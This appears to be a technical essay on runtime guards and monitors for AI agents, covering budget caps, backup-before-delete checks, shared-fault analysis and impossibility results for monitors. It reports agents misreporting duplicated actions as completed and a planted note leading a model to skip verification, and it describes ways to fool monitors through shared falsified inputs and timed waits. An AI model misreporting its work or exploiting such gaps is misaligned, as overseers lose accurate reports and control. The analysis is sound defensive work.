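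David Clark and David Wilson built checks of this kind into a model of computer security in 1987. They wanted to keep commercial records correct, whereas military security at the time was mainly about keeping secrets. *Commercial Security*, a University of Cambridge text on their model, explains that a company's data represents some part of its business and can be checked against it. For example, staff can compare the stock list with a count of the goods in the warehouse, or the ledger with a count of the money. Clark and Wilson also wanted different people to handle different parts of a transaction, so that the clerk who orders goods is not the one who records their arrival. An agent that spends money and keeps the only record of the spending lacks this separation.

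### Why a timeout means "unknown"

A request to start a $200 job may succeed even if it times out, but the agent may assume that it failed and send it again. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) point out in *RetryBench* that looking up the job first doesn't settle the question, because a "not found" result is possible in three situations. The request may have ended without starting a job, it may still be on its way and start one later, or the job may already be running but not yet show up in the lookup service. In the last two cases, a second request leaves the company paying for two jobs.

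*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that more checking doesn't always resolve this. Suppose a request times out at time t₀ and then either never runs or runs at t₀ + δ, and that lookups lag behind events by λ. An agent that always completes the task within some time T in the first case must send the request again by t₀ + T. But every lookup gives the same answer in both cases until t₀ + δ + λ. If δ is greater than T + λ, the agent also sends the second request when the first is only delayed, and the action happens twice.

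If the provider guarantees that no request takes longer than Δ, the agent can wait until t₀ + Δ + λ and then check the outside record. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

Li also tested agents in a simulation of six services such as billing, email and software deployment. When an action had taken effect and only the reply was lost, six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated the action in 0.5% of episodes, because they usually checked before retrying. When the request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of episodes. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying still caused a duplicate. Nearly all had waited out the lookup service's documented lag, but that gave them no information about when the original request would finish.

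The agents seldom detected the duplicates, and in 90% of the episodes with one, the agent reported the task as completed. A spending total based on such a report would include one $200 job where the ledger has two, although the agent had tried to be careful and was not trying to deceive anyone.

A lookup that doesn't yet show recent events may even do harm. Leading models duplicated 28 to 31% of actions that they could look up but not safely repeat, but only 13% of actions with no lookup. Without a way to check, they usually asked a human operator, who could see what had happened. An agent that gets "not found" tends to conclude that the action didn't happen. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) recommends checking the outside state before any retry and found that this prevented many duplicates. This check works once the action's effect is visible.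 Until then, the guard should keep the job classed as unknown and its $200 reserved.

Liu and colleagues consider a retry justified if either the evidence proves that the original request has ended, had no effect and can't have one later, or the service guarantees that a repeat will do nothing new. Services give that guarantee through an idempotency key, a unique label on the request. The service acts at most once on requests with the same label.

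When Li gave every service such keys, the rate of duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key off the first request or changed it on the retry. With delays of between 40 seconds and two hours, a policy of waiting up to an hour got the action done exactly once in 84% of episodes and took 50 minutes on average, compared with 94% and a minute and a half when the guard attached the keys.

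The guard should attach the key itself, because an agent's choice of key can depend on the prompt's wording. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key and an invalid one. The model retried with the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", but in 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key".

### Deciding with missing or conflicting evidence

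Computer scientists studied how to check rules against incomplete records well before language-model agents existed. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (2011) presents a method that checks privacy rules, such as those in the US health privacy law HIPAA, as far as the log allows, then returns a shorter policy to check when more entries arrive. In *Abducing Compliance of Incomplete Event Logs*, Chesani, De Masellis and colleagues (2016) distinguish strong compliance from conditional compliance, which rests on assumptions about events missing from the log. An example of a conditional verdict is "The agent kept to its budget, provided the jobs not yet billed cost what it reported." In *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams*, Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2017) deal with monitors that receive messages late or never, and allow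 a third verdict besides true and false.

An auditor can wait for the next batch of entries before reaching a verdict, but a guard has to decide on a deletion request immediately. *Cognitive Admission Control* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a guard designed for this problem. For each kind of action, a policy lists obligations, which are conditions that need evidence before the action can go ahead. For example, deleting a volume might require a backup, and the only accepted evidence would be a reading from the backup service that is less than a minute old.

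Each piece of evidence comes as a receipt, which records the claim, the type of evidence, the source, what it covers, the time of the observation, the version of the system's state and any other sources it depends on. The receipt also carries a signature or similar protection. The guard ignores receipts that are inauthentic, too old, of the wrong type or about the wrong thing. The agent may collect receipts and suggest checks, but it can't change the obligations or mark them as satisfied.

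For each obligation, the guard then looks for valid evidence on both sides:

| Valid evidence that the condition holds | Valid evidence that it doesn't | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Satisfied |
| No | Yes | Violated |
| Yes | Yes | Unknown, because the evidence conflicts |
| No | No | Unknown, because evidence is missing or unusable |

If the policy ranks sources, only the highest-ranked evidence counts. For example, if it ranks the backup catalogue above a monitoring dashboard and the two disagree, the guard uses the catalogue and doesn't treat the disagreement as a conflict. If two catalogues of equal rank disagree, the matter is unknown, and the guard can't settle it by picking whichever receipt comes first.

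The guard allows the action only if every obligation is satisfied, and refuses it if any is violated. If something is unknown, the guard returns a list of the evidence it still needs, or passes the case to a reviewer if an approval is missing. This is more useful to the agent than a plain refusal. In one test scenario, a database was healthy but the agent had not yet gathered the evidence to show it. All 30 trials were completed with the guard that requested this evidence, and none with a version that simply refused.

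A signed receipt can still be false, because an authentic sensor can report a false value. One of He and Yu's scenarios involves switching a service to the standby copy of its database. A properly signed receipt listed the copy as fully up to date when it lacked recent data. The guard refused the receipt because it came from a static check of the configuration and the policy required a live measurement. A version that accepted any type of evidence made the switch and caused harm in all 30 trials.

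Restricting the type of evidence therefore catches some authentic but false records, but it can't catch a false reading from the right kind of source. Many agent records can't even be authenticated. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on recording what agents do and found little reporting of records that reveal tampering. They treat how a record was produced and how well it is protected against modification as separate attributes.

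### Counting the faults that sources share

A policy can guard against a false reading by requiring two sources to agree. This helps only if no single fault can corrupt both. He and Yu measure that with the structural cut, which they defined in an earlier paper, *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026). It is the smallest number of root faults that can reach enough sources to decide the outcome:

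κ = min { |F| : F ⊆ B, and for some group C in Γ, F ∩ D(v) ≠ ∅ for every source v in C }.

Here B is the list of root faults the company has considered, D(v) is the set of those faults that can affect source v, and Γ contains the groups of sources whose agreement is enough to allow the action.

Suppose the guard deletes volume 17 only if reports a and b both show that it has a backup. The only sufficient group is then {a, b}. If both reports draw on the same inventory, an error in that inventory is a single fault f that can affect both. Then D(a) = D(b) = {f}, the set F = {f} reaches every source in the group, and κ = 1. The second report adds no protection against inventory errors.

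Now let each report draw on its own inventory, with D(a) = {f} and D(b) = {g}. No single fault reaches both reports, so F has to be {f, g} and κ = 2.

That result depends on the list of faults. If someone discovers that both inventories copy their entries from the same database every night, a database fault h joins both sets. Then F = {h} is enough, and the cut falls back to 1. He and Yu prove that discovering a shared cause can lower the cut but never raise it. The agent also belongs on the list wherever it has permission to write. If it can edit entries in both inventories, it can produce two matching false reports by itself.

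Adding more sources under the same rule doesn't help. Suppose any two of three reports can authorize a deletion, and two of them share an inventory. The cut is 1 because corrupting that inventory corrupts both reports. It stays at 1 if the company adds a fourth, separate report, because the original pair can still authorize the deletion. Requiring three of the four reports to agree raises the cut to 2. Using different language models as reviewers doesn't help either if they all read the same corrupted data.

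The cut counts faults but does not reflect how likely they are. Two independent inventories that are each wrong one time in ten have a cut of 2, and they are both wrong at the same time one time in a hundred. A single inventory that is wrong one time in a thousand has a cut of only 1 but is safer.

He and Yu tested their guard in 2,730 simulated trials of the database switch, running seven controllers through 30 variations of each of 13 scenarios. Their full guard completed the switch safely in 120 of its 390 trials and never caused harm. A controller that checked only whether the agent had permission caused harm in 180. A third controller re-read the live state and the agent's permissions just before acting but ignored shared faults. It also completed 120 switches safely, but it caused harm in 30 other trials, all from a scenario in which one fault lay behind all three sources that approved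 the switch. The full guard refused in that scenario because it calculated a cut of 1 and the policy required at least 2. When the three sources had separate roots and the database was healthy, the full guard completed every switch.

He and Yu built this scenario to contain a shared fault and told the guard which sources shared it. The trials therefore show that the software enforces a cut when someone supplies the dependencies, but they don't test the harder task of finding hidden ones. The 30 variations changed only names and quantities, so zero harm in 390 trials can't be used to estimate the failure rate in real use. A competent check of the live state did equally well on everything except the shared fault. The guard also refused all 30 switches in a scenario where the database was healthy but the evidence was unavailable.

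### When the agent and the guard share inputs

In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) examined attacks on inputs shared by an agent and its safety gate, using a detailed simulation of a local power grid with 26 solar installations. The agent asks to let some installations export more power, which raises the voltage on nearby lines. That voltage must stay within 5% of its nominal value. A conventional safety gate predicts the new voltage with a model of the grid and blocks the request if the prediction is too high. But the agent and the gate use the same estimate of the grid's current state, which relies on readings that the solar units send through their vendors' cloud services.

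Xia gave an attacker control of those readings. The attacker made the voltage look lower than it was, which led the conventional gate to approve 95% of unsafe requests. Without the attack, the gate would have rejected 99% of them. The gate included standard tests for bad data, but these detect readings that conflict with one another, and few other measurements covered the same parts of the grid. The agent and the gate agreed because both relied on the same false data.

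Xia's alternative takes evidence from customers' smart meters, which reach the operator by a different channel. The gate picks the four metered points where the request should raise the voltage most. At each point j it requires

yⱼ + Δvⱼ ≤ V_max,

where yⱼ is the meter's current reading, Δvⱼ is the predicted rise and V_max is the limit. The gate then runs a probe. It applies a quarter or half of the requested change, measures the actual rise and compares it with the prediction before allowing the rest.

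Xia also tried other ways of using extra readings, and the differences were large:

| What the gate did beyond the conventional check | Unsafe requests approved under attack |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% |
| Read the solar units' voltages again and compared them with the estimate | 94% |
| Compared four smart-meter readings with the estimate | 58% |
| Recalculated the voltage from the four smart-meter readings | 3.2% |
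| Recalculated the voltage and ran the probe | 3.1% |

The 58% result shows the risk of relying on reconciliation. In that version, the gate compared the estimate with an independent record and kept using the estimate because the difference was within tolerance. The attacker needed to falsify the voltage at only a few points, by amounts that ordinary meter error could explain. The gate did far better when it used the independent reading in the safety calculation instead of the estimate. Using the reading directly also worked better than blending it into the estimate. When Xia fed the same four readings into the estimate and set both gates to reject about as many safe requests, the blended version approved 32% of unsafe requests and the direct check approved 8%. This is another reason for the cloud company to enter the ledger's figure rather than average it with the agent's report.

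The gate with the probe also rejected 22% of safe requests, though every request in the test was close to the limit, where meter error matters most.

Xia then let the attacker target the new gate and found a gap. The gate read the current voltage from the meters but calculated the predicted rise from the solar units' own reports of their output. A unit that falsely reported running near its maximum seemed to have little room to increase, so the predicted rise was too small. These attacks got 87% of unsafe requests through. Xia closed the gap by starting the prediction from the export limits the operator had set. Attacks tailored to the gate then got 20% of unsafe requests through. The cloud guard has a similar gap if it takes the cost of the next job from the agent.

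The probe alone did nothing against false readings, and the gate still approved 94% of unsafe requests. The probe did help when the company's records were wrong. In some tests, the records placed a solar unit on the wrong phase (one of the three wires that carry the supply). The conventional gate then approved 42% of unsafe requests, the meter check 28%, the probe alone 21% and the two together 12%. The meter check was weaker here because, although the smart meters were independent of the attacker, the list of which meter was on which wire came from the same faulty records.

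The cloud company's guard could also probe a deletion by first disconnecting volume 17 for a day and watching for failures in production. If the label "staging" is wrong, a service will probably fail while the data still exists. The test would miss a service that reads the volume once a month, and disconnecting a production volume is itself a change that needs approval.

Xia also tested three Claude models as the agent, with access to the meters and no gate to stop them. Under attack, they usually checked the meters without being told to, and none of the 174 unsafe requests led to a violation. But a planted note saying that verification was not required led Claude Haiku 5.5 to approve two unsafe requests without reading a meter. Claude Sonnet 5.5 approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places. Xia's gate blocked all three when applied to the same decisions.

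In a later test, the agents could call the gate as a tool. Haiku did so in 93% of episodes and Sonnet in all of them. Making the call compulsory did not reduce violations, because the gate had missed nearly all of those that remained. These results come from one simulated grid and one family of models. They suggest that capable agents will often reconcile their information if they have an independent source, but a guarantee can't depend on them always doing so.

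### What a delay costs

Between comparisons, the guard has only the agent's figures, but the company can calculate how much damage a false report could do in that time. Suppose the guard compares its total with the ledger every 15 minutes and allows at most four jobs between comparisons. Suppose also that the provider stops any job once it has cost $200, and that at each comparison the ledger shows the full cost of every job the agent has started.

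At 14:00 the ledger shows $999. The agent then starts four jobs and reports a cost of 25 cents for each. The guard's total rises to exactly $1,000, so it allows all four. Each job really costs $200, and by 14:15 true spending is $1,799. Had the ledger shown $1,000 at 14:00 and the agent reported costs of zero, spending would have reached $1,800. No false report can do worse, because

S ≤ C + n × m = 1,000 + 4 × 200 = 1,800,

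where S is true spending, C is the cap, n is the number of jobs allowed between comparisons and m is the most that a job can cost. At 14:15 the guard sees the real total and blocks every further job that day, so the company can lose the extra $800 only once a day.

The company could reduce the possible overspend to $100 by allowing two jobs between comparisons and having the provider stop each at $50, but the agent would get less work done. Comparing at random times wouldn't lower the maximum overspend, since the agent could still use its whole allowance before the next comparison. To keep spending under $1,000 despite the delay, the guard would have to count each unconfirmed job at its $200 maximum.

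The calculation depends on the ledger being complete. If charges appear six hours late, the 14:00 comparison covers only jobs started by 08:00. By 14:15 the agent could have started another 100 jobs since then, four in each of 25 quarter-hours, and the possible overspend would be $20,000. A failed comparison also increases the possible overspend. The guard should therefore grant the next four jobs only after a successful comparison, not whenever 15 minutes have passed.

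A company can decide to accept the cost of overspending, but it cannot recover a customer's data once the only copy is deleted. If the agent reports a backup that does not exist and the guard allows the deletion at 14:00, a comparison with the backup catalogue at 14:15 detects the loss too late to prevent it. The comparison has to come before the deletion, unless the provider delays deletions, as Railway now does.

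## What can be guaranteed without a trusted source

Reconciliation needs a second record that arrives in time, and a company doesn't always have one. Its operators may approve changes by telephone, or its backup script may leave no trace except the agent's message. The guard must then either rely on facts that the agent wrote or decide without them. Some guarantees are still possible, but they prevent some useful work, and a short proof shows that no guard can avoid this loss.

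### Why every guard makes one of two errors

Suppose the agent reports "backup complete" and asks to delete volume 17. The guard receives the same input whether or not the backup exists. The deletion is harmless if the backup exists, but otherwise it destroys the only copy of the data.

Write r(x) for everything the guard reads in situation x, and g for the rule that turns this input into a decision. Suppose an action is safe in situation x and unsafe in situation y, and r(x) = r(y). Then

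g(r(x)) = g(r(y)),

so the guard makes the same decision in both situations. If it allows the action, it allows harm in y. If it blocks the action, it blocks safe work in x.

Deciding at random doesn't help. A guard that allows the action with probability p lets the harm through with probability p and blocks the safe work with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1, so the guard can lower one only by raising the other.

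*Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) proves the same result for any monitor that sees only part of a system's state. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) extends the argument to agents that behave randomly. A safe agent and one that leaks secrets can produce the same run, so a monitor that sees only that run either raises a false alarm or misses the leak.

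The proof assumes nothing about how the guard works, so it still applies if a more capable language model replaces simple code but reads the same input. It also doesn't assume that the agent is malicious.

An honest agent's reports are informative on average, but a guarantee also has to cover an agent that always writes "backup complete", whether or not the backup exists. The guard can, however, safely use reports that make it stricter. If the agent says that volume 17 serves production, the guard can block the deletion, and the only harm from a false report is that some work doesn't get done.

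### How many false sources a guard can tolerate

The proof does not apply if some part of the guard's input differs between the safe and unsafe situations. But a company may have several sources without knowing which are false. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) worked out how many false sources a monitor can tolerate in a mobile phone network.

Two meters measure the load on one radio cell, where anything above 1 is an overload. If one reads 0.4, the other reads 1.3, and an attacker controls one of them, the monitor can't tell whether the cell is overloaded. With a third meter, at least two readings are true, so the monitor can believe whichever value two meters share. In general, tolerating q false meters requires at least 2q + 1 meters in total. Equivalently, the company must be able to remove any 2q meters and still learn the load from the rest.

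In a real network, no single channel shows the load on every cell. But load spreads to neighbouring cells, so a monitor can work out some loads by combining several channels over time. A system is 2q-sparse observable if any 2q channels can be removed and the rest still determine its whole state.

Al-Eryani studied a learned controller that balances load between cells. A monitor hands control to a simpler, verified fallback when the load gets too close to the limit. The main theorem assumes exact measurements, an immediate handover, and a controller that can push the system into the states the monitor can't detect. Under these assumptions, a monitor that interrupts only when the load is too close to the limit can guarantee safety against q corrupted channels if and only if the system is 2q-sparse observable.

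The number doubles because the attacker only has to make a safe state and an unsafe state indistinguishable to the monitor. Suppose the two states would produce different readings on four channels, and the attacker controls two of those channels. The attacker makes those two match the safe state. The other two correctly show the unsafe state, but the monitor would receive the same four readings if the state were safe and the attacker had falsified those two instead.

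Knowing which sources are trustworthy removes much of this doubt. Al-Eryani's example is a ring of six cells. Six channels are based on reports from phones, which an attacker can influence cheaply by owning phones, and the rest are counters inside the base stations. With three counters, the monitor tolerates two corrupted channels if any of the nine could be false. If the attacker cannot corrupt the counters, it tolerates the corruption of all six phone-based channels, because the three counters alone are enough to determine the state. With only two counters, it tolerates one corrupted channel, whether or not the attacker can corrupt the counters.

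The monitor also needs less information if the safety rule is narrower. In the ring with two counters, it tolerates three corrupted channels instead of one when the rule concerns only the total load, not the load on each cell. Similarly, the cloud guard doesn't need the cost of each job if it can show that the total is below $1,000.

### What carries over to tool calls

The figures of two and six don't carry over to tool calls. Al-Eryani's test for sparse observability relies on linear equations for how load spreads, and the proof scales up a hidden difference until the load passes the limit. A storage volume doesn't behave linearly. Even for radio networks, the figures come from one small ring and are sensitive to small changes in the model. When Al-Eryani refitted the equations from data with an error of about 0.14%, the calculated tolerance for the ring with two counters rose from one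 channel to three, although the real system had not changed.

The reasoning about identical inputs does carry over, because it needs only a set of possible situations and a record of what the guard reads. Wakaiki, Tabuada and Hespanha (2017), in *Supervisory Control of Discrete-event Systems under Attacks*, proved a version for systems that move in separate steps, as an agent does when it makes tool calls. Their supervisor, like a guard, permits or blocks events on the basis of logs that an attacker may have altered. It can enforce a rule exactly, blocking every forbidden event and no permitted one, when two conditions hold:

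- Every event that would break the rule is one the supervisor can block.
- No two permitted histories can produce the same altered logs if the next event is permitted after one history and forbidden after the other.

If the attacker can add and remove entries in certain logs, the company takes every pair of possible attackers, discards all the entries that either could alter, and checks whether the remaining entries are sufficient. In one example, an intruder must carry out a series of break-ins before reaching a secure service, and a different log records each one. The supervisor has to admit legitimate users and refuse the intruder, who may have tampered with one log. This is possible with three or more logs but not with fewer.

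Wakaiki and colleagues add that if the company knew which attacker it faced, it would only have to discard the entries that attacker could alter. The company can learn this by auditing write access. If the audit shows that the cloud agent can edit one log, the guard can ignore that log, and the company doesn't need extra logs to outvote it.

### Monitors that read only what agents write

Some proposals for governing groups of agents use a trust score, which measures how well each agent's messages match what the others expect. Al-Eryani proves that a monitor whose only input is such messages cannot tolerate even one corrupted channel, because an attacker can influence everything it reads.

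To test this, Al-Eryani built a trust score for five agents that read overlapping sets of measurements, then falsified some of the measurements. Every agent drew the right conclusion from its data and reported it honestly. The load left the safe range at step 16 and eventually reached 35 times the limit, but no agent's trust score fell below 0.48. The score did catch the fault it was designed for, dropping from 1.00 to 0.02 when one agent gave a wrong report. Five cloud agents that confirm a backup by reading the same false note would also agree with one another.

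*Safety Does Not Compose* proves a related limit for monitors that read only an agent's transcripts, for attacks spread over several rounds of work that each look harmless. If the full set of transcripts, including any memory fed back to the agent, has the same probability distribution in attacked and harmless runs, the monitor's detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. To catch 95% of the attacks, it would have to raise an alarm in 95% of the harmless runs. Storing the transcripts for longer doesn't help, because they contain no information that separates the two kinds of run.

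A monitor detects every attack if it checks a record outside the transcripts that always reveals the attack and never gives a false alarm. For example, the backup service's catalogue could reveal a false "backup complete" report if the guard checks it before the deletion.

The assumption of identical distributions is strong, and the paper doesn't claim that its own test attacks satisfy it. When transcripts differ, a monitor can beat chance, as Yang, He and colleagues' detector for coding agents did. But its success rate applies only to the reports in that test, and an agent that learns which differences the monitor looks for can remove them.

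### Acting on every possible state

A guard can prevent unsafe actions without knowing the true state. Let T be the facts the guard can trust, and let X(T) be the set of states consistent with them. The guard allows an action only if the action is safe in every state in X(T). The true state is always in that set, so the guard never allows an unsafe action.

No other safe guard with the same facts could allow more actions in a single decision, because if an action is unsafe in even one situation in X(T), a guard that allows it will cause harm whenever that situation is real.

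Suppose the billing ledger shows $900, no charges from earlier jobs are pending, and the provider stops any job once it has cost $200. The agent proposes two jobs and estimates $50 for each. A guard that uses these estimates allows both, because they bring the total to exactly the $1,000 budget. If each job runs to its limit, spending reaches $1,300. A guard that uses the $200 maximum for each job allows neither, because the first could already bring spending to $1,100.

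The rule in general is to allow the next job only if

L + 200 × (k + 1) ≤ 1,000,

where L is the ledger's total and k is the number of jobs that the guard has allowed but the ledger doesn't yet show. At a ledger total of $500, the guard allows two jobs and refuses a third until a charge appears. This removes the overspend of up to $800 that was possible when the guard trusted the agent's figures between comparisons.

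Al-Eryani compared several monitors under one attack on the radio network, with exact measurements and a load limit of 1:

| When the monitor hands over to the fallback | Highest load | Handover |
|---|---|---|
| When one possible state, chosen by the attacker, is too close to the limit | 52.9 | Never |
| As soon as the possible states disagree | 0.228 | Step 5 |
| When the worst possible state is too close to the limit | 0.580 | Step 13 |
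| The same, but using the state at the start of the measurement period | 18.5 | Step 18 |

Considering the worst possible state kept the network safe and let the learned controller run longer than stopping at the first disagreement did. The last row shows that the calculation must include what may have happened since the latest trusted reading. In the cloud example, a guard that used the ledger's total without the k unposted jobs would make the same mistake.

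A further theorem covers measurement errors of limited size. If the monitor always acts on the worst possible state, sparse observability affects how often it interrupts the controller unnecessarily, but not whether the system is safe. With too few trustworthy channels, the set of possible states becomes so large that the fallback runs permanently.

The attacker can also still cause some interruptions. Anyone who can push the radio network towards its limit can trigger the fallback at will. An attacker who takes over the cloud agent can start several trivial jobs, which the guard counts at $200 each, and so block all further work until the charges appear.

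*CA-Observability of Discrete Event Systems under Cyber Attacks* (Zheng, Shu and Lin, 2026) applies the same approach to systems that move in separate steps. The attacker can alter both the supervisor's observations and its commands. When these attacks make it impossible to enforce a rule exactly, Zheng, Shu and Lin build a supervisor that tracks every state consistent with what it has observed and enforces a stricter rule. They also show that there may be no single least strict rule. For example, a company might be able to keep either of two useful permissions safely, but not both, and then it has to decide which matters more.

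### Limits that don't depend on recorded state

Some limits hold whatever the records contain. If the guard allows five jobs a day and the provider stops each at $200, daily spending can't exceed $1,000. This guarantee depends only on the guard's own count, the provider's limit on each job, and every job passing through the guard, so it holds even if the ledger or the agent's estimates are wrong.

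The strictest option is to remove the agent's permission to take the action. If its credentials don't allow it to delete volumes, it can't delete one even if it falsely reports that a backup exists. People then have to do the deletions, or the agent can keep the permission in a separate staging account that holds nothing of value.

When an agent needs to keep a dangerous permission, a guard can limit the damage by counting. The guard in *Safety Does Not Compose* counts irreversible actions that break an authorization rule or come with evidence of an attack, and stops the agent when the count reaches a budget B. If up to m irreversible actions can happen between checks, the agent can take at most B + m − 1 irreversible actions that break the rules, however long it runs. With a budget of three and a check after every action, the maximum is three. This bound doesn't depend on any language model's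 judgement.

However, the count leaves out harmful actions that appear to follow the rules, such as deleting a volume that the record shows as backed up because of a false report. The paper proves only that the expected number of such actions is at most m/δ, where δ is an assumed minimum probability that a checker catches them in any round in which they occur. The cloud guard should therefore count every deletion, including those that look correct. With a limit of two deletions a day, false backup reports can cause the loss of at most two volumes a day.

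A company can also make an action reversible. If the provider keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours and the company checks each deletion against the backup catalogue within 24 hours, there is time to restore a volume that had no backup. The agent must not have permission to shorten the delay or empty the store of deleted volumes. The company must also be able to restore everything the agent might delete, and to do so before the 48 hours end.

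Al-Eryani found that the fallback controller can fail even when the monitor has correct data. In one test, an attacker sent real traffic to a cell and falsified nothing. The monitor handed over control properly, and the fallback kept the network safe with two extra sessions per period. With five, it failed because it wasn't powerful enough to remove the load.

Human approval helps only if the person has information that the guard lacks. An operator who reads "backup complete" in the agent's message and clicks "approve" has the same input as the guard, so the proof about identical inputs applies to the operator too. The operator can supply the missing trusted source by opening the backup service and looking for the backup.

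The last resort is to halt the agent. Baheri and Wei, whose certificate limits the probability of harm for every agent behind a guard, assume that halting is always possible and always safe. This assumption doesn't automatically hold for the cloud agent, because halting it doesn't stop a job that is already running and could leave a database half moved between servers. The provider's limit has to stop the job, and the company has to make sure the agent can pause a migration safely at any step.

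The company also has to decide what ends a halt. *Safety Does Not Compose* tested this with a risk score that rose to 0.8 after evidence of an attack. The guard blocked a sensitive task while the score was at least 0.5. When the score fell by 30% each round, an attacker who waited one round always failed, but one who waited two rounds succeeded in 97% of runs. When the score never fell, the attack failed after every wait tested. But in a separate test where nobody could clear the score, no harmless run finished all its tasks. Someone other than the agent needs a way to lift the block, and they can't rely only on the agent's statement that the problem is solved.

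### Keeping effects within what the guard approved

All of these limits assume that a permitted call does what the guard expects. If the agent calls a script named "restart server" and the script also deletes a volume, a limit on deletion requests won't count that deletion. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) states this assumption as a formal condition for agents that change while they hold a permission, for example by learning new skills or adding tools.

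They describe an effect by its type and by what it touches, such as "delete" and "volume 17". A user sets a ceiling B, which is the full set of effects the agent may ever cause under that permission. At any moment the agent has a set of active permissions P within the ceiling. The guard works out the set of effects that call a requests, Req(a), and allows the call only if they all lie in P. The condition is that the actual effects of the call in system state S, written Eff(S, a), stay within the effects the guard approved:

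Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B.

If this holds for every call, every consequential effect passes through the guard, the agent can't change the guard, and any agent it delegates to stays under the same ceiling, then no effect falls outside what the user authorized. This remains true even if an attacker controls the agent's memory, tools and instructions.

The guarantee doesn't depend on anything the agent reports. If the ceiling covers only the staging account, the agent can't delete a production volume, even if it labels the volume "staging". But the ceiling limits only the effects of a call, so it can't enforce a condition about the world, such as "only if a backup exists". If it permits deletion in the staging account, the agent can delete staging volumes that have no backup.

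Something also has to enforce the condition, and Zhang and Zhang leave the choice of mechanism open. The provider can use credentials that permit only restarts, so any hidden deletion fails. Another option is the system Sistla and colleagues built, which runs a command in a disposable layer and inspects the results before keeping them. Zhang and Zhang offer a formal model and have not measured how well it works in practice. They also acknowledge that users may struggle to choose a ceiling, because a high one guarantees little and a low one interrupts useful work.

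Companies may want to start an agent with few permissions and add more as it proves reliable. Zhang and Zhang show when this can strengthen the guarantee. Suppose the cloud agent may start one job a day, and five a day once it has recorded ten successful jobs. If the agent writes those records itself, it can raise its limit to five at any time, so the company can guarantee only that it won't start more than five jobs a day. Starting with one job a day may still reduce accidents. To guarantee a lower limit, the company has to require something the agent can't produce, such as an operator's signature or an evaluation that somebody else runs.

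### Bounded error and chosen error

Safety can still be guaranteed when the record is incorrect if there is a limit on how wrong it can be. van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026), in *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, prove this for physical systems controlled through noisy sensors. They assume known limits on the noise and on the error in the estimated state. They calculate a region around the estimate that must contain the true state as it changes, and keep the whole region safe.

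For spending, the calculation is a subtraction. If the recorded total R is never more than e dollars too low, and v is at least the true cost of the next job, the guard can require

R + v ≤ 1,000 − e.

If the recorded total may be off by up to $30, the guard stops when it reaches $970. The rule works even if someone chooses the error deliberately, as long as it stays within $30.

An agent that writes its own total can make it wrong by any amount, so no margin is large enough unless something else limits the error. The provider stops each job at $200, so three unposted jobs can't total more than $600. Al-Eryani does something similar for the radio network, scoring each channel by how far an attacker can move it, from zero for a trusted counter to infinity for a channel the attacker can forge freely. In one configuration, the network could tolerate an influence of about 0.13 on every phone-based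 channel at once, where an overload is 1. This kind of margin doesn't help with a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a backup exists.

Random errors may have no maximum size, but if they occur at a steady rate, the company can still limit the probability of harm. This doesn't work for an agent that misreports selectively, because its errors don't occur at a steady rate.

Baheri and Wei's certificate shows how much error a statistical guarantee can absorb. They allow its Markov assumption, that the rest of the history adds nothing to the predicates and the call, to be slightly wrong. Take any two histories that look the same to the guard and lead to the same call, and add up the differences between their probabilities for each possible next state. If that sum is never more than η, the limit on the probability of harm over T steps rises by at most

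½ × T × η.

The factor of one half corrects for double counting, because the sum includes both the probability added to one outcome and the same probability taken from another. With ten steps and a tolerance of 0.02, this adds ½ × 10 × 0.02 = 0.1 to the limit, so a certified limit of 3% would become 13%.

This doesn't cover an agent that can write anything. In the earlier example of the approval file, replacing the honest agent with a model that always wrote "approved" lowered the probability of an approved change from 1 to ½ and raised the probability of an unapproved change from 0 to ½, so η is 1. Over ten steps, this adds 5 to the limit on the probability, which makes the limit uninformative because no probability can exceed 1.

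The company can't make the certificate valid by declaring a small tolerance and checking it against the logs, because the tolerance has to cover every history that any permitted agent could produce, and the logs hold only some of them. The added margin for this tolerance also applies only if the engineer listed every possible outcome at the start. It suits small flaws in the choice of predicates, such as failing to capture that a file system responds slightly differently after a long session.

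### The price in blocked work

A guard that permits only the halt command is safe whatever the facts are. Baheri and Wei include it in their theory to prove that a safe guard always exists, but they call it useless. The practical problem is to find a safe guard that blocks less.

In the simulations, how much the guard forbade depended heavily on the environment and the data. On a small grid with a dangerous area in the middle, it forbade 50.5% of the possible combinations of state and call. It would have forbidden 25.5% if surplus data had not been discarded to keep the statistics valid. In the simulated file system, it forbade only 4.2%. A cruder rule, which forbade anything that appeared in the logs fewer than ten times, forbade 80.2%.

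These percentages are a poor measure of how much work was lost. A competent scripted agent completed its file-system task 99% of the time under both the 4.2% guard and the 80.2% rule, because neither blocked any call the task needed. An agent with more varied work would be more likely to need a forbidden call. A company should therefore measure the loss by counting how many of its own tasks go unfinished.

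Suppose the cloud agent's jobs really cost $50 each, the provider stops each job at $200, and charges appear six hours after a job starts. The agent always has more jobs waiting. The guard counts every unposted job at $200:

| Time | Ledger total | New jobs the guard allows |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | $0 | 5 |
| 06:00 | $250 | 3 |
| 12:00 | $400 | 3 |
| 18:00 | $550 | 2 |

The agent runs only 13 jobs for $650, although the budget would have paid for 20, because the cost of each job is unknown until the charge appears.

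The company can recover most of it without trusting the agent. If the provider stops these jobs at $60 instead of $200, the guard can allow 16 at midnight and three more at 06:00, for a total of 19 jobs and $950. A job that needed more than $60 would stop before it finished, so the company has to set the limit from past charges in the ledger rather than the agent's estimates.

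## Wording and testing the safety claim

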